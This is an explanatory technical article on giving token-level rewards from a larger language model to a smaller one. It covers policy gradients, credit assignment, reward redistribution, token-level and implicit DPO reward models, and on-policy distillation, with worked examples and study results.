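# Token-level rewards from a large language model for training a smaller one

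## How a language model learns from rewards, and what a larger model can add

In training with token-level rewards, a smaller language model, the student, writes a response, and a larger one, the teacher, scores each token (a word or word fragment). Training then makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use the technique to pass on skills such as mathematical reasoning at low cost. It also bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because it lets one system correct another in far more detail than human reviewers could manage. The technique grew out of an older form of training that gives each response a single score.

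### A response as a chain of choices

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the prompt and the text it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that ends the response.

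Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set this out as a Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, meaning the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token $y_t$. The rule that gives each possible token a probability at each prefix is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Adding a given token to a given prefix always yields the same new prefix, so all the chance in the process lies in the policy's own draws, and the probability of a whole response is a product:

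$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

A language model has to write a text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. But if the text already exists, the model can compute its probabilities for all the tokens in a single pass, as Han and Hu note. A large model can therefore grade a text much faster than it could write one.

### From preferences to a score

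A model fresh from pretraining continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic remedy. Developers first train the model on example answers. Then people compare responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns the whole response into one number, $r(x,y)$. The training assumes that the chance of people preferring response $y_c$ to response $y_r$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

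$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means the higher-scoring response is preferred in about 88% of comparisons. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the collected comparisons. The comparisons for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, covered 33,000 prompts with four to nine ranked responses each. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. When a program can check answers, as in mathematics or programming, developers often skip the reward model and have the program return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

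The language model then trains to earn a high score without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A policy that maximizes the reward model's score without any constraint ends up producing text that scores well but reads badly or makes no sense. Lambert adds that many developers now drop the penalty when a program checks the answers.

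### The policy gradient

Nobody can differentiate a person's preference or a pass/fail verdict with respect to $\theta$. The policy gradient gets round this with an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward $J(\theta)$ thereby becomes an average over responses that the model itself samples. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, it splits into one term per token:

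$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Each gradient term gives the direction to move the parameters to make its token more likely after its prefix. The size of the reward $R$ in front sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether to move in that direction or the opposite one.

Raw rewards make a noisy multiplier. On an easy prompt nearly every response scores well, so the update pushes nearly everything up. Subtracting a baseline helps, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen: the probabilities at a prefix always sum to one, so an equal push on every token cancels out. The natural baseline is what the policy could expect from that prefix anyway, which gives the form that most current methods approximate:

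$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t,y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The advantage $A^\pi$ rests on the value function $V^\pi$, the expected future reward from a prefix if the policy $\pi$ writes the rest. With $r_t$ for the reward at token $t$,

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} r_k \,\Big|\, s_t\Big], \qquad A^{\pi}(s_t,y_t) = r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

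A positive advantage means the token was better than the policy's average choice at that point. If the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, the value of a prefix is the chance that the policy will finish with a correct answer. A token's advantage is then the amount by which it changes that chance.

### One verdict for three hundred tokens

Trainers rarely know the true advantages, so they estimate them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work, trains an additional network to estimate the value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now popular for reasoning models, does not need this network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, compares each response's score with the group's average, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response.

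Suppose a model writes a 300-token solution to an algebra problem that it solves 60% of the time. The first 119 tokens are correct and raise its chance of success to 70%. At token 120, the model writes a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the chance drops to 5%. It isn't zero because the model could still correct the error, but it doesn't, and the final answer is wrong.

| Part of the response | True advantage, summed | Signal from one shared score |
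|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–119, sound | +0.10 | −0.60 on each token |
| Token 120, the wrong sign | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Tokens 121–300, correct steps from a wrong line | −0.05 | −0.60 on each token |

The true advantages add up to −0.60, which is the final reward of 0 minus the expected reward of 0.60 at the start. The shared score assigns −0.60 to every token, so it penalizes the other 299 tokens as much as the one that caused the failure. Sound opening steps also occur in correct solutions, where they receive +0.40, and over enough samples the two methods give the same average gradient, so the shared score is unbiased. But these errors take many samples to average out, and most of each update is noise.

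Researchers call a reward sparse if it arrives only at the end of a response and dense if it arrives at every token. *TLCR* (2024) describes the standard method as giving the reward model's score only to the last token. The earlier tokens get [no relevant feedback](#) beyond the KL penalty, which measures how far the model has drifted from its original version, not the quality of its text.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, states that reinforcement learning on a final score provides a roughly fixed number of bits of information per response, regardless of length, while feedback on every token provides an amount that grows with the length. The company compares learning from a final score to learning chess without a coach, where the player finds out who won each game but not which moves decided it. *SAEPO* (2026), which proposes its own way of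 assigning credit to tokens, still identifies spreading one outcome over a whole response as the bottleneck.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a brute-force method, VinePPO, that stops at an intermediate prefix, has the policy finish the response several times, and uses the average reward as the value of that prefix. The estimate needs no extra network, but it takes a lot of computation. Sampling eight continuations from each prefix of the algebra solution would mean generating 2,400 continuations to grade a single response.

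### Two directions of divergence

Comparing a student with a teacher requires a measure of how far their probabilities differ at a prefix. The KL divergence comes in two directions. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $v$ running over the vocabulary,

$$\text{forward:}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}$$

$$\text{reverse:}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid s_t)}$$

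Both are zero when the two models agree exactly. Otherwise they can rank the same students differently. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, where A and B are good continuations and C is a blunder:

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Vague student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |

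Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, so it penalizes the narrow student for giving B almost no probability. Reverse KL averages over the student's choices, so it penalizes the vague student for putting a third of its probability on C. For this reason, forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking". The KL penalty in the training objective above is a reverse KL, with the reference model in place of the teacher.

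### Copying the teacher's text

The simplest way to use a larger model is ordinary distillation, in which the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student trains to give each token of those answers a high probability. This needs no reward model, and every token provides a training signal. On average, it amounts to minimising the forward KL on prefixes the teacher wrote.

Training a small model on a larger model's answers works, but further gains take increasing amounts of data. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a larger reasoning model's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the trained model scored 60% on AIME 2024. By extending the trend line, the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

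The AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is a three-hour contest for strong secondary-school students. It has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade the answers. There are two versions each year, and the benchmark "AIME 2024" usually means all 30 problems from both. Each problem is then worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between single runs are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

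Ordinary distillation is flawed because the student is trained to continue text by a stronger writer but in use must continue its own. Once it makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it is continuing a kind of text that its training data did not cover, so it has not learned how to recover. Lambert calls this gap by its established name, exposure bias, and borrows an analysis from robot imitation learning in which the accumulated loss can grow with the square of the length. In the worst case, a student that goes off course with probability 0.001 per token and never recovers would write about 41 off-course tokens in a 300-token response and about 2,050 in a 3,000-token response, fifty times as many for ten times the length. Lambert cautions that the original theorem does not carry over exactly to language models, which match whole distributions rather than single actions. Thinking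 Machines mentions another weakness from earlier research, that a student can learn a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

### Probabilities, rewards and values

A larger model can provide three things besides text, and all three can be applied to text that the smaller model, the student, wrote. The first is the probability that the larger model would have chosen each token, given the student's text up to that point. On-policy distillation uses these probabilities to score every token.

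A larger model can also supply rewards by scoring a response, a step or a token in place of human judges or a reward model. Cost is a strong argument for this. Lambert puts a single human preference judgement at a dollar or more and an AI judgement at less than a cent. Lambert also warns that AI feedback has little noise but a strong bias, so its errors tend to point the same way and more data will not average them out.

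Finally, the teacher can supply values, which are estimates of the reward still to come from a given prefix. These could be used for $V^\pi$ in the advantage formula, which is often estimated by a value head, a small output layer on the student. However, a value depends on which policy continues from the prefix. The student may be unable to finish a half-written proof that the teacher would complete nine times out of ten.

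A larger model may judge better than the student because it can often solve the problem that the student got wrong. In one example from Thinking Machines, a model with 235 billion parameters penalised the tokens that began the phrases leading a 4-billion-parameter student astray. The larger model's judgement may still not suit the student, because it reflects how the larger model would continue the text. Thinking Machines got slightly better results for its 8-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size than with one four times as large.

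## How token-level judgements are read out of a large model

A large language model's probabilities for a student's tokens measure how likely the text is, not how good it is. Researchers get scores from such a model in one of two ways. In the explicit method, they add a layer that outputs a score, as in an ordinary reward model, and adapt it to score single tokens. In the implicit method, they leave the model unchanged and compute a score by comparing its probabilities with a reference model's.

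### Spreading one score over the tokens

The easiest way to get token rewards is to divide an ordinary reward model's single score among the tokens. If the shares add up to the original score, the division changes when rewards arrive but leaves each policy's average total reward the same, so it cannot change which policy is best.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the score by attention. Attention is the mechanism by which language models combine information from different tokens: each layer computes weights that set how much each token contributes. Chan and colleagues took the weights from the reward model's last layer at the point where it computes its score, averaged them over the layer's parallel units, and rescaled them to add up to one over the response. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight of token $t$,

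$$r_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y)$$

A token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the response's score. The reward model already computes the attention weights, so the method adds almost no computation. But the weights are never negative, so all tokens in a response get rewards of the same sign, and the correct steps of a failed solution are still penalised.

In a dialogue test with a reward model of 3 billion parameters and a policy of 7 billion, dividing the score among tokens by attention gave an average reward of 6.55 during training, compared with 5.78 when the whole score arrived at the end. Dividing it equally, which uses no information about which tokens matter, gave 6.44, so most of the gain came from spreading the reward out. Attention made a clearer difference when the small model GPT-2 learned to write positive film reviews. The average reward was 8.32 with attention, 7.21 with the single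 score and 6.60 with equal shares.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, used differences between scores instead. A reward model reads from left to right, so its scoring layer can output a number after every token as well as after the last. The reward for a token is the change it causes in this running score:

$$r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{<t})$$

Li and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and answers "Yes", followed by a sentence of explanation. "Yes" receives the largest share of the response's score of 0.8, and later tokens receive small positive or negative amounts. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the score of the prompt alone.

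The rewards from token $t$ onwards add up to $r(x,y) - r(x,y_{<t})$, which is the original score minus the running score just before token $t$. The running score depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline in the policy gradient. How much this helps depends on how well the running score predicts the final one. The reward model's training doesn't ensure that it predicts well, because the model was trained only on complete responses.

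With LLaMA-7B as the policy on a question-answering dataset, the method reached an average score of 3.475, compared with 1.455 for PPO with a single final score and −0.428 for attention shares. These scores come from the reward model that training was maximizing, so GPT-4's comparisons are more informative. GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 59.5% of cases and the untrained one in 20.5%. For ordinary PPO, the figures were 33.5% and 31.5%. The advantage shrank with the newer Llama 3 8B, whose win and loss rates were both about six points higher than with ordinary PPO. On summarization, Llama 3 8B did no better with the method than with a single final score.

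Li and colleagues also added random noise as large as the spread of the rewards to each token's reward, then corrected the last reward to keep the total unchanged. Training with these noisy rewards still worked better than training with a single final score, so a good training result is weak evidence that the individual token scores are right. Li and colleagues caution that their method cannot accurately reward the steps of a mathematical argument or a program.

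Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but work on the same idea continues. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention weights a heuristic proxy for importance and replaces them with Shapley values from game theory, which credit each piece of text with its average contribution over all the orders in which the pieces could be added. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) starts with a reward model that scores each step of a response and uses its gradients to estimate how the score would change if a padding token replaced a given token. This avoids rerunning the model once per token. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses gradients to predict whether the training update at a token would raise the reward, and gives more weight in GRPO to tokens where it would.

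### Training a model to score each token

Redistribution can only extract what a reward model learned from scoring whole responses. The alternative is to train a model to score every token, but people rarely label single tokens. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used a larger model, Anthropic's Claude-2, to supply the labels. Claude-2 made the smallest edits that would improve the worse response in each pair from a preference dataset. One response named oxygen, silicon and iron as the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust; the edited version replaced iron with aluminium and adjusted the explanation. The original and edited versions formed a new preference pair that differed only where something was wrong.

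The reward model outputs a score $r_t$ for each token, and a response's score is the average. For an edited response of length $T^+$ and an original of length $T^-$, the loss is the usual preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{T^+}\sum_t r_t^{+} - \frac{1}{T^-}\sum_t r_t^{-}\Big)$$

If the two versions have the same length and the unchanged tokens score the same in both, the scores of those tokens cancel and the loss depends only on the edits. Neither condition holds exactly, and an unchanged token can score differently after an edit because its prefix has changed. Xu and colleagues do not prove that the approximation is sound.

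Claude, acting as judge, preferred the resulting 7-billion-parameter policy to OpenAI's Davinci003 in 51.6% of comparisons. A policy trained in the ordinary way won 46.5%. When the reward model was trained on the same edited pairs but gave only one score per response, the policy won 51.2%, so the edited pairs explain nearly all of the improvement. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points. Token-level rewards did shorten the time training took to reach its best result, from four hours to two. Because Claude also edited the pairs, some of the gain may be conformity to Claude's preferences.

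Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, dispensed with edits. Their Q-function reward model (Q-RM) needs only pairs of better and worse responses. A Q-function, written $Q(s_t,y_t)$, is the expected reward from a prefix onwards once a given token has been chosen; subtracting the value $V(s_t)$ gives the advantage. Q-RM is a large language model adapted to output one number, $Z(s_t,y_t)$, for each token of a response, and it trains on the loss

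$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{1}{T^+}\sum_t Z(s_t^{+},y_t^{+}) - \frac{1}{T^-}\sum_t Z(s_t^{-},y_t^{-})\Big] - \gamma\Big)$$

With the published settings, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$, the better response's average has to lead by 10 before the formula gives even odds, so training pushes the scores far apart. Apart from these two constants, the loss has the same form as the one for edited pairs. Chen and colleagues also argue that $Z$ can be used in place of the Q-function of the best possible policy, because the two differ only by an amount that is the same for every token at a prefix. They drop the normalizing term from the loss by assuming that the best policy almost always picks the same token at a given prefix. As support, they measured very little randomness in the token choices of a 70-billion-parameter chat model. The trainer can then subtract a learned value from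 $Z$ and use the result as the advantage in PPO, or use $Z$ directly in REINFORCE, the plain form of the policy gradient.

The loss depends only on averages over whole responses, so any sensible pattern within a response has to come from comparing many responses. For example, a certain wrong number might appear only in rejected answers. Chen and colleagues therefore had nine types of language model write 108 answers to each training problem. Sorting these by correctness gave 45,364 pairs for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 94,941 for MATH, a set of competition problems. The reward model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was about 23 times the size of the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

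| Reward used in PPO | GSM8K, % correct | MATH, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 63.08 | 27.57 |
| Single final score | 66.26 | 27.22 |
| Attention shares | 65.75 | 27.69 |
| Implicit token rewards | 68.67 | 27.39 |
| Q-RM | 72.23 | 32.95 |

All the reward models in the table were the same size and had the same training data. On GSM8K, Q-RM matched the accuracy of the single final score with about a twelfth of the training samples. The table slightly overstates Q-RM's advantage, because PPO was not the best way to use a single score. RLOO, a method that compares several responses to the same prompt, reached 68.99% on GSM8K and 31.51% on MATH with one score per response, which cuts Q-RM's lead to 3.2 and 1.4 points. The lead was even smaller on general instructions, where Q-RM with REINFORCE had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.07% against a GPT-4 model, compared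 with 26.53% for the single score.

The large reward model helped but was not essential. When Chen and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters as both reward model and policy, Q-RM still beat the single score and the implicit rewards. They nevertheless recommend a stronger reward model, because scoring tokens is harder than scoring responses. The single-score and implicit reward models were better than Q-RM at telling correct GSM8K answers from incorrect ones, yet they trained worse policies. Accuracy on whole responses, the standard test of a reward model, is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its token scores.

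### Deriving a reward from probabilities

The implicit route rests on a property of the training objective from the introduction, in which a policy earns reward and pays a penalty for drifting from its reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q\**, worked out what this objective implies for each token. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the most that any policy can expect to earn from prefix $s_t$ onwards, after paying the penalties still to come. It is called a soft value because it includes those penalties, and it is zero once the response is finished. Choosing a token brings its immediate reward and leads to the next prefix:

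$$Q^*(s_t,y_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

At each prefix $s$, the best policy maximizes the expected $Q^*$ minus the penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,v) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)}\Big]$$

The solution raises the reference model's probability for tokens that lead to high reward and lowers it for the others:

$$\pi^*(v \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,v) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_v \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,v)/\beta}$$

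The soft value is exactly the amount needed to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and substituting the expression for $Q^*$ gives the central identity:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,y_t) - V^*(s_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Anyone who has both models can compute the left side by running each of them once over the text. The right side is the token's reward plus the change in value, which is its advantage. (Rafailov and colleagues include the reference model's term in their definition of $Q^*$, but they arrive at the same identity.) When the terms for a whole response are added up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends remain:

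$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(x,y) - V^*(s_1)$$

In an invented example, a three-token response fails and receives a final reward of 0. The soft values before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Token | Value before | Value after | Implicit reward | Probability compared with the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
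| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 2.7 times higher |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | about 150 times lower |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.7 times lower |

The implicit rewards add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5. The second token accounts for most of this decrease, even though there was no reward or penalty at that step.

In practice, the trained model often comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO puts the sum of log-ratios into the preference formula in place of the reward. The starting value is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels:

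$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big)$$

Token scores can be a by-product of training a model on preferences between whole responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a variant that trains on answers labelled correct or incorrect instead of pairs of responses ranked by preference.

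Rafailov and colleagues looked for such scores in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. For a post about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job, they altered a correct summary to mention $250,000 and a management position. The implicit rewards identified both errors, while the other tokens kept similar scores. They present this as a qualitative observation from a few examples. In a larger test, they searched for summaries to which the trained model gave a high probability. Keeping five partial summaries at a time, instead of one, improved the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

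### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

Response-level preferences do not determine how a score divides among tokens. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each prefix and is zero at the end of a response, and define new rewards:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The total reward for a whole response changes by $-\Phi(s_1)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt, so comparisons between responses don't change. In the three-token example, the rewards (0, 0, 0), (+0.1, −0.5, −0.1) and (−0.5, 0, 0) are all compatible with the same preferences, although the last assigns the whole penalty to a token that improved the response's prospects.

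Rafailov and colleagues show that all such reward functions also lead to the same optimal policy. The implicit reward is the one in which each token's reward is its advantage, and it is selected by the requirement that probabilities sum to one at every prefix. This requirement determines the token scores uniquely if training fixes the score of every possible response, but real preference data cover only a tiny fraction of responses, so many models with different token scores fit the same pairs. The scores from explicit models such as Q-RM are even less constrained, because the loss constrains only an average and the scores at a prefix need not sum to any particular value.

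Implicit rewards are closely related to running-score differences. From token $t$ onwards, the implicit rewards also add up to the final score minus a baseline, $r(x,y) - V^*(s_t)$. But $V^*$ is the value under the best policy, so the first token's +0.1 may not hold for a weaker student. Correcting for this requires an estimate of the student's own values, which a value head is trained to provide.

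### When the model is not the optimum

The identity holds only if the trained model is the optimal policy for the intended reward. Rafailov and colleagues point out that every language model is optimal for some reward, so the log-ratio of any two models with the same vocabulary can be read as a token score. But that reward may not be the one developers intended, and it may not vary smoothly from one token to the next.

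Chen and colleagues found that a DPO-trained model gave large rewards to line breaks in both correct and incorrect solutions, but not to the dollar amounts that determined whether a solution was right. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards during a training run. The overall ranking of tokens by reward gradually approached the final ranking, but the top fifth of tokens had only limited overlap with the final top fifth, so which tokens get the most credit depends partly on when training stops. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* identifies a mismatch in the variant trained on correctness labels. Training fits the log-ratio of a complete response to its label, but users then read the log-ratio of an unfinished response as a forecast of correctness.

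Very small probabilities can also make log-ratios misleadingly large. If a token's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log-ratio is 6.9, ten times that of a token whose probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, though both models would almost never write the first token. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found such "junk" tokens when searching a whole vocabulary for the highest implicit rewards. It multiplies each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which makes the junk token's score negligible and leaves the other token's at about 0.2. A student rarely samples a token to which both models give almost no probability, but when it does, the score can be large and mean very little.

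The zero point is also misleading. If the reference model writes the text, the expected implicit reward at a prefix is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)}\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, averaged over the reference model's own outputs, is negative whenever the two models differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses, because developers usually train the reference model on those responses first. A negative score may therefore reflect how far the trained model has moved from the reference model and be weak evidence about the token. Comparing the scores of tokens that follow the same prefix is safer than relying on their absolute values.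 The scores also depend on which reference model is used.

### How implicit and explicit reward models generalize

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models under nearly identical conditions. They trained one of each from each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same preference pairs and the same loss. The explicit models had a scoring layer on top, and only the formula for the reward differed. They measured how often each model gave the preferred response the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

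| Training data | Test data | Explicit, % correct | Implicit, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

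Explicit models did better than implicit ones when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, but implicit models did better in one case, when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this exception to future work.

A smaller experiment, with four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, isolated the effect of wording. The models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, from four fixed phrasings of each. Both kinds of reward model were always right on the original phrasings. The explicit models were also always right on paraphrases, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. They almost always scored a paraphrased disagreement above a paraphrased agreement.

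Razin and colleagues trace this to the effect of a single training step. An explicit model computes its score from a hidden representation, a vector that summarizes the text. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so raising one response's score raises the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit model can raise a response's reward only by raising the probability of its exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens after a prefix add up to one, so making "Yes" more likely takes probability from other tokens, possibly including "Sure". The mathematical analysis assumes that hidden representations stay fixed, but experiments that trained the whole model showed the same pattern.

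They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model could not produce a single correct cycle, but it recognized them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, so it did not need to learn to write answers in order to judge them.

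The wording problem is serious for token-level rewards because students write their own text. A student that expresses a sound idea in words absent from the teacher's preference data may receive low scores, and training will then push it towards the teacher's phrasing. Razin and colleagues scored complete responses, so their results bear on single tokens only indirectly. An implicit score for a response is the sum of its token scores, so if it ranks two responses wrongly, some of the token scores must be wrong. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct token scores, however, because errors on individual tokens can cancel in the sum. The explicit models' better rankings also don't prove that their token scores are better, as suggested by Q-RM, which ranked responses less accurately but produced stronger students. The largest model Razin and colleagues compared had 8 billion parameters, so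 it is unclear how much of the gap between implicit and explicit models persists in the much larger models that would serve as teachers.

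## The teacher's probabilities as a reward for every token

On-policy distillation gives every token a reward without preference data, a scoring layer or a separate reference model. The student writes a response, and the trainer compares the probability the student gave each token with the probability the teacher would have given it. The reward is the difference between their logarithms:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

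The formula has the same form as the implicit reward, but the student replaces the fixed reference model. The rewards therefore change during training and shrink towards zero as the student comes to match the teacher.

### One training step

A training step, as Thinking Machines describes it, has four parts:

1. The student writes several responses to each prompt, and the software records the log-probability of every token.
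2. The teacher processes each response in a single pass, which yields its own log-probability for the same tokens. It writes nothing.
3. The trainer subtracts the student's log-probability from the teacher's and uses the result as the token's advantage.
4. A policy-gradient step makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

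Software for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already implements most of this method. If the ordinary reward is set to zero and the teacher replaces the reference model, the penalty becomes the whole objective. Thinking Machines notes that this can be a one-line change. The small model, which takes less compute to run, does the slow work of generating responses. Training can also use unfinished responses, which can't be graded by checking the final answer.

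In this form, the method needs a teacher and a student that divide text into the same tokens. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, which are easy to get from a model with public parameters but not always from one that a company offers only as a service.

Suppose a student has to solve 2x + 6 = 10 and writes "2x = 10 + 6 = 16, so x = 8". It should have subtracted the 6, and the right answer is 2. With invented probabilities, three of its tokens might receive these rewards:

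| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "10", a sound step | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| "+", the wrong sign | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |
| "8", the wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

Almost the entire penalty falls on the wrong sign, because the student was twenty times as likely as the teacher to write it. The wrong answer, 8, gets almost no penalty, because it follows correctly from the 2x = 16 that the student had already written, so the teacher gives it a high probability.

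The same thing happened in the real example from Thinking Machines in which a large teacher penalised the start of each misleading phrase. The student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. Its final answer was wrong but received no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

This is a reasonable way to assign blame, because a penalty on "8" would teach the student to write conclusions that don't follow from its own working. But since a token's reward measures how likely the token is to come next, a false statement can get a high reward after an early mistake.

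### Why the log-ratio can replace the advantage

The aim at each prefix is to reduce the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. Differentiating the divergence with the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(v \mid s)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s)\big]$$

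The last term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The remaining term is the policy gradient with the log-ratio in place of the advantage, and a minus sign because the aim is to reduce the divergence. A small enough step that uses $r_t$ as the advantage therefore reduces the divergence at that prefix on average.

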